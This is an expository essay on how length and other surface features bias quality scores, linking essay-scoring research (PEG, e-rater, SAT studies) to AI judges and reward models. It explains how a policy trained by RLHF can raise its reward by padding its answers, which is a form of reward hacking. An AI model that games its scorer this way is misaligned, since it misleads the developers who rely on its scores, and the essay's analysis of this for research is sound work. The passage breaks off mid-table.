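# Construct-irrelevant features in learned judgments of response quality

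## What a quality score is supposed to measure

A quality score is a number that stands for how good a piece of writing is. Suppose a program scores two answers about the health benefits of regular exercise. One names three benefits in forty words, while the other uses eighty words for the same three because it restates each one and then summarizes them. If the program scores the longer answer higher, the difference must come from something other than content, since the extra words tell the reader nothing new. Length is a surface feature, meaning a property of a text that anyone can see without judging its substance. Lists, bold type and an assured tone are also surface features, and quality scores can vary with any of them.

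Developers use quality scores to compare and train language models, and training for high scores reinforces whatever raises them, including features irrelevant to quality. Researchers in educational testing have worked for decades on a similar problem in scoring student essays. Anyone who finds that irrelevant features affect the scores can adjust the scores statistically or change the rubric, the raters or the task. Choosing among these options requires a clear idea of what the score is for.

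The effect of length on a scorer's judgments depends on the scorer and the test. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used a fixed string of harmless padding to test AI judges (language models prompted to score or compare responses). They measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the smallest judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and roughly 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, cite an audit of 21 judges that found verbosity bias below 0.011 in every one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to make answers wordier, and report that the models they tested preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time.

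One of the sample pairs in that last study, about exercise, is less clear-cut than the invented case above. The short answer says in ten words that exercise helps the heart, the muscles and stress. The long answer uses forty-one words and also mentions half an hour a day of jogging or cycling and the hormone cortisol, details that some readers would want. Whether a higher score for the long answer is an error depends on what the score is supposed to measure, which the two texts alone don't show.

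### Construct, score and validity

Testing specialists use the word "construct" for the quality a score should measure, such as writing ability or knowledge of chemistry. For a chatbot's answers, the construct is usually helpfulness, which often includes truthfulness and safety.

Much of the field still uses the account of validity that Samuel Messick, a psychologist at Educational Testing Service, gave in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Messick counts any summary of consistent performance as a score, whether or not it is numerical. Validity is a judgment about how far evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on scores. It is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test. Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, quotes the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who likewise said in 1971 that one validates an interpretation of data. The 2014 edition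 of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME) publish jointly, takes the same position.

What a score is supposed to measure determines whether it should reflect features such as length. Suppose a model predicts which of two answers paid raters will pick, and the raters tend to prefer long answers. Its score should rise with length if it is meant to forecast their choices, but the same score is wrong as a measure of helpfulness. Messick makes the same argument about reading skill in a test of subject knowledge. Someone who only wants to predict a later performance that itself requires reading can treat reading skill as relevant, but someone who reports the result as subject knowledge cannot.

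Chen and colleagues also mention a rival to Messick's account, in which an instrument is valid only if differences in the attribute cause the differences in the score. The two accounts agree about the padded exercise answer, because its score changed while its helpfulness did not. Messick's account is broader because it also covers the consequences of using a score.

### Two threats to validity

Messick names two ways a score can fail. Construct underrepresentation means that the score misses important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores differ consistently because of something other than the construct. In his account, every assessment has both problems to some degree.

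Preferences between medical answers show both problems. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the answers that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than those that lost, while preference was negatively associated with the safety-critical items of a clinical rubric. The comparisons failed to capture safety, an important part of a good clinical answer, and favored longer answers even though length itself is not part of clinical quality.

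Construct-irrelevant variance can lower or raise a score. Construct-irrelevant difficulty arises when something outside the construct makes a task harder for some people. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so poor readers appear to know less about the subject than they do. Construct-irrelevant easiness arises when some people can do well for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a musician in a sight-reading exercise has rehearsed the piece beforehand. A scorer biased towards length produces both effects, because it overrates padded answers and underrates correct one-line answers to one-line questions. In a pairwise comparison, only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so overrating one and underrating the other amount to the same error.

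What counts as irrelevant depends on where one draws the construct's boundary, which Messick calls "a tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is an irrelevant influence on scores in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of "mathematical power", the broader construct in the standards that the American National Council of Teachers of Mathematics published in 1989.

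The two threats also need separate checks. Chen and colleagues hold that a valid judge should change its verdict when an edit changes the construct, and otherwise keep it. Their construct was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. With the seven judges set to be about equally steady, the verdict stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that altered the construct. A judge that always returned the same verdict would pass the first check perfectly, so removing a dependence on length is not enough to show that the remaining score measures quality.

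### Why more ratings do not remove the effect

The usual remedy for an unsteady score is to average more ratings, which reduces noise. Averaging does not remove construct-irrelevant variance, which Messick describes as "excess reliable variance", because the same error recurs in every rating.

A small model shows the consequence. Let the score that rater $j$ gives to response $i$ be

$$s_{ij} = q_i + b\,\ell_i + e_{ij},$$

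where $q_i$ is the quality of the response, $\ell_i$ its length in standard deviations from the average, $b$ the number of points that one standard deviation of length adds, and $e_{ij}$ noise that is independent from one rating to the next. If length and quality are unrelated, the average of $k$ ratings varies across responses by

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{s}_i) = \mathrm{Var}(q) + b^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{k}.$$

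Only the noise term contains $k$. As an example, we can use invented variances of 4 for quality, 1 for length and 5 for noise. The last column of the table is for two equally good answers that differ by one standard deviation in length, with normally distributed noise.

| Ratings averaged | Share of variance from quality | From length | From noise | Reliability | Correlation with quality | Longer answer wins |
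|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | 62% |
| 10 | 73% | 18% | 9% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 84% |
| 100 | 79% | 20% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 99.9% |

Averaging more ratings raises the score's correlation with quality, up to a ceiling of about 0.89. But it also doubles length's share of the variance. Reliability, the share of the variance that would recur if new raters scored the same responses, climbs towards 1, but it includes the variance due to length. Averaging makes the comparison between the two equally good answers worse, because the longer one scores higher slightly more than half the time with a single rating and almost every time with a hundred.

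Raters differ in their taste for length, and averaging their scores cancels those differences but leaves the average taste in place. Better texts may also tend to be longer; essay scores, for instance, correlate with essay length. If so, the variance of the scores gains another term, $2b\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,\ell)$, which no one can attribute wholly to quality or wholly to length.

AI judges behave much as the model predicts. Yang, Hou and Yang sampled the same judge several times and took the majority verdict. Their smallest judge was right on 46.3% of comparisons with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Mixing different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families the task of deciding how one sentence bears on another, and computed how many independent votes the panel was worth:

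$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}},$$

with $k$ the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ the average correlation between their errors. At the measured correlation of 0.391, nine judges carry the information of 2.18, and no number of similar judges could get past about 2.6. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong together, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A different panel of ten judges, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), was worth 3.51, and neither model family nor prompt style nor training seed accounted for the shared errors. These two results concern shared errors of every kind, so they do not show that length is the cause. They do show that a larger panel is a poor defence against any bias its members have in common.

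A consistent scoring error does the most harm when it affects one side of a comparison more than the other. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that tried to count false assertions by AI agents working in teams. Its judge counted every statement that conflicted with the truth, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring rule. Such reports were more common under one of the conditions being compared, so the error biased the result instead of adding noise. Similarly, if a new version of a model writes longer answers than the old one, a judge's preference for length will make the new version look better.

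Agreement among people does not establish that a score measures quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, warn that raters who agree closely may have converged on surface cues. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that both human and AI judges favour answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct.

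### From preferences to a score, and from a score to a model

A reward model is a model trained on preference judgments to give a response a numerical score. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a rater preferred. The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

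$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the reward. If the rewards are equal, a rater is equally likely to prefer either response. If one reward is higher by one point, the rater has a 73% chance of preferring that response, and if it is higher by two points, an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to every response's reward changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

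Training looks for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable. That amounts to minimizing, on average over the pairs,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is a preference loss, a training objective computed from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Nothing in it represents the reason for a choice. Suppose that raters who face two equally helpful answers pick the longer one 60% of the time. The reward gap that fits their behaviour is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points in favour of the longer answer. More data from the same raters will pin that figure down more exactly without making it any smaller.

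An AI judge doesn't need this kind of preference training. A developer writes the criteria into a prompt, and the language model returns a grade or a choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the two kinds of scorer. A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a number, while a judge used for comparison takes a prompt and two responses and returns the winner. Aggregating the judge's choices gives win rates between models.

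In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the first step is to fit the reward model, and the second is to adjust a language model, called the policy, so that responses with high reward become more probable. The raters only slightly favored length, choosing the longer of two equal answers six times in ten. But the fitted reward model gives the longer answer the extra 0.41 points every time, so the policy can raise its score on every prompt by writing more.

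*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) summarizes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) as optimizing the language model directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. The DPO loss favours the preferred response in each pair over the rejected one. It has no separate term for length, but length can still affect it because the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its words.

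Developers can check a reward model by its agreement with human choices that were not in its training data. Shepard warns that a test and the criterion used to check it can agree because they share a bias. In her example, arm length appeared to predict how fast people packed goods on an assembly line because of the arbitrary distance at which examinees sat from the materials. Human preference labels can introduce the same kind of shared bias. Chen and colleagues trained predictors using only the surface form of paired responses, and these reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections, where guessing would get about half. A reward model's high agreement with such labels is therefore partly agreement about form.

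*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations express no real preference, so we need to ask what the labels measure before asking how to combine them. That order seems right regardless of how many annotations turn out to express no preference.

### What carries over from testing

Nearly all of this vocabulary applies easily to language models. Messick allowed that scores could describe objects as well as people, and gave the quality of artistic products as one example. He also observed that a student's portfolio can support conclusions about both the work in it and the student.

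An essay test scores a person, using the text as evidence of ability, while a reward model scores the text itself. *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of Performance Assessments* (Messick, 1992) separates the assessment of a performance as such from its use to assess competence. This distinction affects how length should be treated. A student who fills three pages in half an hour has shown some fluency, and an examiner of writing ability might fairly give credit for that even if the essay would be better at two. The person reading a chatbot's answer gains nothing from the system's fluency, and a language model can easily double its output, so extra words count in favour of a response only if they help the reader. Win rates between models are closer to testing, since they describe a model through a sample of its responses.

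Quality scores are also harder to check against outside evidence than test scores are. An examiner can compare a student's score on an English placement test with the student's later writing in ordinary courses. When responses have a checkable answer, a developer can see whether the scorer ranks the correct one first. For other responses, *JudgmentBench* points out, no standard is independent of the judging method, because each method defines quality in its own way.

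The largest difference is how heavily the score is optimized. Students learn what examiners reward, but they sit an exam only a handful of times. A policy in training produces responses for the reward model over and over, and each update moves it towards whatever scored well. In the table above, length accounts for a tenth of the variance in a single rating, but that share describes a fixed set of responses, and training changes the set. A length effect too small to matter in an exam can therefore come to shape most of what the policy writes.

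## What essay scoring found out about length

The link between length and score is often strong in essay exams, and researchers have studied it for about as long as computers have graded essays. Developers of scoring programs tried early on to keep length out of their scores, but it still affected them through other features that correlate with length.

### Trins and proxes

Project Essay Grade, one of the first attempts to grade essays by computer, began at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), Ellis Page coined the terms "trin" and "prox" to describe the problem it faced. A trin is part of the construct, a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as how aptly a writer chooses words. A prox is anything a computer can measure that approximates a trin or correlates with it. Most proxes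 are surface features, such as the proportion of uncommon words.

For the first trial, at least four teachers independently judged the overall quality of 272 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program computed thirty proxes for each essay. Page then used multiple regression to find the weighted sum of the proxes that best predicted the teachers' ratings. The predictions correlated .71 with the ratings, accounting for half of their variance. The table lists six of the proxes.

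| Prox | Correlation with ratings | Weight in the formula | Correlation between two essays by the same student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | .32 | .32 | .55 |
| Variation in word length | .53 | .30 | .61 |
| Average word length | .51 | .12 | .62 |
| Commas | .34 | .09 | .61 |
| Common words | −.48 | −.07 | .65 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 | −.13 | .23 |

The features are standardized, so if two essays match on the other 29 proxes and one is a standard deviation longer, its predicted rating is .32 standard deviations higher. Length has the largest weight of the thirty, although several proxes correlate more closely with the ratings. This is probably because many of the other proxes overlap. Average word length, its variation and the number of common words all reflect vocabulary, so the regression splits the weight among them, while length adds information that the others mostly lack.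 A feature's weight therefore depends on which other features are in the formula, and is a poor guide to how much the graders cared about it.

The last column compares two essays that the same students wrote about a month apart. Word count correlated .55 between them, so writing at length is a fairly stable habit, nearly as stable as using long words. Any scorer that rewards length will therefore give the same student somewhat consistent scores.

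Page also tested the formula on 138 essays by other students, using weights from a separate set of 138. Four teachers had graded the new essays too, and the correlations among the five judges (the program and the teachers) all lay between .44 and .61. In the heading above these correlations, Page asked which judge was the computer.

Critics expected the program to fail on originality, so 32 English teachers rated 256 essays on five traits in 1966, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same thirty proxes predicted every trait. After adjustments for the number of predictors and the unreliability of the ratings, the correlations were .78 for ideas, .78 for creativity and .69 for mechanics. None of the proxes measures ideas. Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored order and sequence, and shuffling an essay's sentences would leave nearly all the counts unchanged. The correlations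 could arise because students with good ideas also tend to write longer essays with a richer vocabulary, or because the teachers' trait ratings partly reflected one general impression, though they did distinguish the traits to some degree.

Page's stated aim was to simulate human ratings "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced". Almost three decades later, researchers tried a newer version of his scoring program on 1,314 essays from a teacher-licensing exam. Page told Education Week (1995) that "the proxes", the measurable features the program used as stand-ins for writing quality, "do a good job". They did reproduce human ratings well, but the people who wrote the essays had no reason to tailor their writing to the proxes.

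### Length in human ratings

Essay-scoring programs learn to predict the scores of human raters, who usually give longer essays higher marks. In *Wordiness*, Powers (2005) reviewed studies of response length and quality, most of which found correlations between .50 and .70.

The SAT, an American college admission test, added a 25-minute essay in March 2005. Critics soon objected that it rewarded length over content. One told a reporter that someone who graded the essays by length alone would be right over 90 percent of the time. The critic based this claim on a limited number of sample essays used to train raters.

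Kobrin, Deng and Shaw checked the objection in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, using 2,820 essays from the first three sittings, a sample built to match the test-takers by ethnicity and language. All three worked for the College Board, which had an interest in defending its test. Two trained readers had scored each essay, for a combined score of 2 to 12, and temporary staff counted the words. The readers' criteria included reasoning, evidence, organization and precise language, but not length.

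Word count correlated .62 with the score, and between .57 and .68 on each of the six essay questions. It accounted for 39% of the variance, a large share but much less than the 90 percent claim implied. The standard deviation was 81.5 words for length and 1.7 points for the score, so an extra hundred words went with a score about 1.3 points higher. Predictions based on word count would typically miss by 1.4 points, compared with 1.7 if every essay were given the average score.

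Essays that reached the second page of the answer sheet averaged 7.4, against 5.3 for the rest. Adjusting for word count narrowed the gap to 0.7 points (7.2 against 6.5). Among essays with the same word count, those that reach the second page do so because of larger handwriting or wider spacing, so the remaining gap is hard to attribute to better writing. Graders may have favored essays that looked longer, as some students believed they would. However, a linear adjustment may not remove the whole effect of word count, which could also explain part of the gap.

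Kobrin and her co-authors argued that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, but that very long essays were not the only ones to do well. One essay of 220 words earned an 11, and one of 329 words earned the full 12. These essays show that fairly short work could succeed, but they are little evidence of whether padding would have raised their scores. To test the effect of length, the researchers suggested writing essays on the same topic with the same examples, varying only the length, and having raters score them in the usual way. Without that experiment, we can't tell how much of the 39% reflects length's contribution to good writing and how much reflects raters rewarding length itself.

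### How length returned to e-rater

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops and scores large exams, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. Burstein and Chodorow, in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (1999), explain that its developers left out direct measures of length because the human raters' scoring guide did not include length as a criterion. For each essay question, e-rater computed about 52 features of 270 essays that human raters had already scored. A stepwise regression then selected the features that best predicted the scores, usually 8 to 12.

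Length could still affect the result through raw counts. Two of the five features that the regressions selected most often were the number of words such as "would" and "might" and the number of terms that develop an argument, such as "because". Both counts tend to grow as an essay gets longer. Another of the five scored the vocabulary of each argument in an essay separately and combined the results as

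$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j + n}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of arguments and $a_j$ the score of argument $j$. If every argument in an essay scores 5, this feature comes to 4.0 with two arguments, 5.0 with five and about 5.5 with ten, before rounding. Burstein and Chodorow describe it as a small adjustment for essays with few or many arguments. It gives a writer credit for making more points of the same standard, and more points usually take more words.

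In *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) measured how much better an automated scorer predicted readers' scores than essay length alone. On essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, an early version called e-rater99 explained little of the variance in scores beyond what length explained. A later version, e-rater01, did significantly better and depended less on length, without subtracting anything for it. Chodorow and Burstein credit its greater reliance on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary.

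The next version went further, and amounts to an early case of normalization, a statistical adjustment that removes a score's dependence on a surface feature. As Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe it, the program combined ten features into a weighted average, and its developers took "great care" to make those features relatively independent of length. A long essay contains more errors than a short one of the same standard, so the program divided the number of errors by the number of words. It did this separately for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Because many essays have no errors of a given kind, it first added one to each count, and then took a logarithm:

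$$\log\frac{\text{errors}+1}{\text{words}}.$$

Adding one to the error count brings back some of the length effect. If two essays have no grammar errors, and one is 100 words long and the other 400, their adjusted rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 400, so the program treats the longer essay as cleaner. Attali and Burstein note this effect. Similarly, if a 100-word essay with three errors is pasted in twice, the errors double to six, but the adjusted rate falls from 4 per hundred words to 3.5. The effect is arguably fair to a point, since 400 clean words are better evidence of good grammar than 100, but a pasted copy adds no evidence.

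Length had a larger way back through two other features, organization and development. The program divided each essay into discourse elements, such as a thesis, main points, supporting ideas and a conclusion. Organization measured how far the essay fell short of a five-paragraph plan with three supported main points. Further main points earned nothing extra. Up to that limit, organization therefore amounts to a count of the elements present, and development was their average length. If every word belongs to some element, then

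$$\text{total words} = \text{number of elements} \times \text{average words per element}.$$

A longer essay could get a better score on organization or development. The limit on main points weakens this link but doesn't remove it, because a writer who has included every expected part can still lengthen each one. These two features generally had the highest weights in the regressions. For seventh-grade essays, organization had 33% of the total weight and development 20%. Developers could also let experts set the weights, but the features would still measure the same things, even if they counted for more or less.

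Perelman, the writing specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had made the 90 percent claim about the SAT, objected to these two features. His *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments* reports that Attali and Powers (2008), in *A Developmental Writing Scale*, found both so closely correlated with word count that they could use length in place of the two together. He argues that a string of rambling, unconnected sentences does not develop an idea, however long it is. He objects similarly to the vocabulary features, which credit long and rare words even where a plain one would be better. Another pair of features compares an essay's words with those of earlier essays at each score level, and Perelman points out that a student can use the expected words without making sense of them.

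Perelman's objection to organization and development seems right. The developers normalized the error counts, yet gave the most weight to two features that together come close to a word count. Features that are harmless alone can add up to a measure of length, so someone checking a score has to measure how much the total depends on length, as well as checking each feature. However, Perelman goes too far when he says that automated scoring matches human grades almost entirely because of length. The ETS comparison found that e-rater01 predicted readers' scores significantly better than a version that had done little better than length alone. He also blames the exam format, since the correlation between length and score weakens when students have more time to write.

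### Why agreement with raters was not enough

Developers usually defended their programs by showing that the programs agreed with human readers as often as the readers agreed with each other. Burstein and Chodorow reported that both rates were about 92% for the early e-rater, counting two scores as agreeing if they were the same or adjacent on a six-point scale. But they also calculated that a program that gave every essay the most common score, a 4, would agree with the readers about 84% of the time on the essays they studied, which were mostly by non-native speakers. A program could therefore reach a high agreement rate while using little information about each essay.

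Attali and Burstein cite the common finding that a program that considers only length agrees with human readers almost as well as the readers agree with each other. They conclude that "such a system is not valid". Perelman quotes this passage to criticize their own product.

A machine's scores can correlate more closely with a reader's scores than another reader's do, although Attali and Burstein say they cannot. Each reader's scores contain noise, and a machine that predicted the average of many readers would avoid adding more. Under the usual assumptions, if two readers' scores correlate at .75, such a machine's scores could correlate with either reader's at up to the square root of .75, or about .87. In Attali and Burstein's tables, e-rater agreed with the second reader at least as well as the first reader did on all but one set of essays.

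As a better test, they compared the scores of two essays, on different questions, by each of almost 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated .59, compared with .58 for the average of two human readers. They also estimated from such data that e-rater and human scores would correlate almost perfectly if both were perfectly reliable.

This test is more demanding, because a score that depends on features peculiar to one essay will fail it. But a plain word count might do nearly as well as e-rater. In Page's data, the lengths of two essays by the same student correlated .55. The students and tasks were different from those in the e-rater data, so the two figures can't be used to rank a word count against e-rater. Still, the correlation in length means that a score may be stable because it reflects how much a student usually writes. A near-perfect correlation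 with human readers leaves the same doubt, since the readers may also favor longer essays.

### Neural networks and language models

Neural scorers learn their own features from the text, so developers do not have to choose proxies, which makes a dependence on length harder to see. Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, looked for it in two essay collections. In ASAP, the standard collection from a public competition, the correlation between length and score averaged .70 across eight essay questions. In a TOEFL collection, the average was .59.

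Their method was to give a simple network more information about length and see whether it improved. Such a network produces an output $h_t$ for each of the $L$ words in an essay and usually averages them. Jeon and Strube divided by the average length $\bar{L}$ of all essays on the question instead:

$$\frac{1}{\bar{L}}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t \;=\; \frac{L}{\bar{L}}\times\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t.$$

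The right-hand side is the usual average multiplied by the essay's relative length. Pasting an essay in twice would double the new quantity but leave the usual average roughly unchanged.

On ASAP, the change raised agreement with the human scores from 73.6 to 76.6, about level with the 76.4 of much more elaborate neural systems. (The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which discounts chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily; 100 is perfect.) On the TOEFL essays, the network was right about 64% of the time with or without the change, while a more elaborate network reached 66.7%. The authors conclude that neural systems may do well on ASAP partly because length and score are strongly correlated in that collection.

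The results for individual questions make the evidence weaker than the averages suggest. About 70% of the gain on ASAP came from the eighth question, where agreement rose from 53.6 to 70.6, and that was the only question on which length and score were not highly correlated. On the other seven, the average gain was about one point. The simple network still performed about as well as the elaborate ones on those questions, so the comparison provides some evidence, but it doesn't show what the elaborate networks had learned.

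As a remedy, Jeon and Strube added evidence about content. They compared the words in each essay with those in low-, middle- and high-scoring essays on the same question, and fed the differences to the network. With a pretrained language model as the base, agreement on ASAP rose to 78.6, and accuracy on the TOEFL essays rose from 71.9% to 72.8%. Both figures measure agreement with the same human scores, so they are evidence that content helps to predict those scores, but not that the scorer depends less on length.

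Experiments that change a text without improving it give more direct evidence. Singla and Shah (2020) altered essays and ran them through leading scoring models. Changing up to a quarter of an essay by adding unrelated content did not lower its score, and on average raised it. Ravindran and Choi (2025) duplicated whole responses and scored them with a transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models. The average score rose by 0.93 on a six-point scale.

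*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) cites that result and repeats the duplication on a scorer of a different design, where scores fell. In this scorer, language models from the GPT-5 family first judge whether a response shows particular behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. A regression trained on human ratings then weights those judgments to produce a score from 1 to 5. The behaviours come from the skill that the question is meant to test, so length can affect the score only if it changes which behaviours the models judge to be present.

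The test presents students with a difficult situation at work or school and asks what they would do, or what the people involved should have done. It measures skills such as collaboration and critical thinking, and treats spelling, grammar and structure as irrelevant. Walsh and Ivan took 545 answers, averaging 54 words, and rescored each one with four kinds of added text. The last column gives the change in score, in standard deviations.

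| Added text | Average words | Average score | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill tested | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the situation | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

The restatement is the cleanest test of length because it made answers 77% longer without repeating them or adding anything of value. The average score hardly changed. Duplication looks strange in itself, and the authors think it lowered scores by making the answer less clear. The stock phrase raised scores by about a sixth of a point on the five-point scale. It is partly relevant because it describes an attitude that the test is designed to reward, but a student can memorize it and attach it to any answer. It also narrowed the spread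 of scores more than the other additions did, which suggests that weaker answers gained the most.

Differences in style also had small effects. Rewriting the answers in much simpler language lowered the average score by 0.19 standard deviations, and using more complex language raised it by 0.10. Random spelling errors had little effect until they reached about a third of all characters, when a human reader would struggle to follow the text.

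Walsh and Ivan both work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test, and they examined only their own scorer. Their study also differs from Ravindran and Choi's in more than the scorer's design, because the answers were short and the test was not meant to measure writing ability. It does show that a scorer built on language models need not reward extra length. Irrelevant material can still earn credit in other ways. When Walsh and Ivan paired answers at random with questions about a different skill, the average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69, but when the new question tested the same skill, it fell only to 2.38. An answer that shows the right general behaviours therefore keeps part of its score even when it was written for a different question.

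## Deciding whether a feature is part of quality

An examiner who finds that long essays get high scores can't tell from the scores alone whether that is a fault. Suppose that better texts tend to be longer, so that quality is $q = a\ell + u$, where $\ell$ is length and $u$ is the part of quality unrelated to length. Suppose also that raters add $b$ points for each unit of length, whatever the quality. The score is then

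$$s = q + b\ell = (a+b)\,\ell + u.$$

A regression of scores on length estimates only the sum $a+b$. If the sum is 0.6, the raters may be entirely fair ($a=0.6$, $b=0$), or length may have nothing to do with quality ($a=0$, $b=0.6$). The scores are the same in both cases, so separating $a$ from $b$ requires either a measure of quality that doesn't come from these raters or an argument about what quality includes.

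Messick also leaves the decision to evidence and argument. He gives the example of communication skill, which is part of "mathematical power" but perhaps not part of mathematical knowledge. The reverse need not hold, since a test of how well students communicate mathematics would still have to consider their mathematical knowledge. He also wants psychologists to separate score adjustments that serve a social goal from claims about what the scores measure. By the same reasoning, a developer's preference for short answers because they cost less to generate is not evidence that short answers are more helpful.

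### The case for length and the case against it

*Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) calls the two interpretations of the length effect the "appropriate heuristic" and "judgment bias" assumptions.

On the first reading, length is a fair sign of good writing. An essay has to state a view, support it and deal with objections, which takes space. In a timed exam, length also reflects fluency, because a student who finds words easily writes more in half an hour. The case is stronger in a foreign language, where a weak student spends so much attention on vocabulary and grammar that little is left for the argument. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a study of primary-school writing in which length correlated .62 with both overall ratings and ratings of meaning and purpose, but only .09 with correct grammar and spelling. If raters marked long texts up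 on everything, the correlation with grammar and spelling should have been higher.

On the second reading, raters reward length because it is easy to see. Scoring guides seldom mention length, yet scores correlate closely with it. Raters also find it hard to keep one feature from affecting their view of another. In an experiment that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite, student teachers let errors in punctuation, grammar and spelling affect their grades despite instructions to grade content alone. Experience doesn't seem to help. In two studies, experienced raters' scores correlated slightly more strongly with length than novices' scores did.

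Perelman concludes that the importance of length is almost entirely an artifact of the short timed essay. Outside testing, he says, hardly anyone has to write at once on a general topic they have never thought about. Teachers and employers usually set a length, and longer papers within the set range are generally no better than shorter ones. In the data he gathered, length shared 40–60% of its variance with scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20% when they had an hour, and 10% or less when they had 72 hours. For untimed psychology essays with a 1,250-word limit, the figure was 1.7%.

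The figures come from several College Board reports, another researcher's study and Perelman's own data from MIT, so the students, tasks and raters differed as well as the time. The decline could also occur without any change in how raters treat length. Suppose raters always give the same credit per word, and length accounts for half the variance in scores at 25 minutes. If more time lets most students reach the expected length, and this halves the spread of lengths, the variance due to length falls to a quarter, from 0.5 to 0.125. The rest stays at 0.5, so length's share drops to 20%. If the spread shrinks to a third, the share drops to 10%. These shares match Perelman's figures for an hour and for 72 hours.

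Defenders of length can accept the same figures, since fluency should matter most when time is short. But the data do support Perelman on the narrower point that we can't assume length means the same thing in other kinds of writing as it does in a 25-minute essay.

### Two studies of the same essays

Fleckenstein and colleagues studied 2,722 students in their eleventh year of school in Germany and Switzerland. The students had 30 minutes to write an essay in English on whether a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than excellent knowledge of the subject. Trained raters at ETS scored the 2,389 valid essays from 0 to 5. To get a single measure of proficiency that did not depend on these raters, the researchers combined each student's English grade, reading and listening test scores, and opinion of their own writing.

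Length correlated only .36 with proficiency. Proficiency and background variables such as gender and cognitive ability explained 38% of the variance in scores, and adding length raised that to 62%. Both results suggest that length is not mainly a sign of proficiency. The coefficient for length was .59 without proficiency in the model and .41 with it, so a correction that removed the full .59 would also remove credit for proficiency. Among equally proficient students, an essay 82 words longer (one standard deviation) scored about 0.3 points higher on average.

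The researchers say these results could favor the bias reading, but note that their measure of proficiency was incomplete. None of its four parts tests writing directly, so skill in building an argument could raise both an essay's length and its score without being measured. The measure also describes a student's general proficiency, whereas the score is for one essay, and a student who happened to have plenty to say about teachers could write more and argue better than usual without being any more proficient.

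The second study was an experiment. The researchers chose 45 of the essays, five for each combination of three expert scores and three lengths, so that length and expert score were unrelated. They used only essays on which both ETS raters had agreed. 84 student teachers who had never rated texts of this kind each rated nine essays with the same scoring guide. The table gives their average ratings.

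| Expert score | Short (up to 261 words) | Medium (262–318) | Long (319 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

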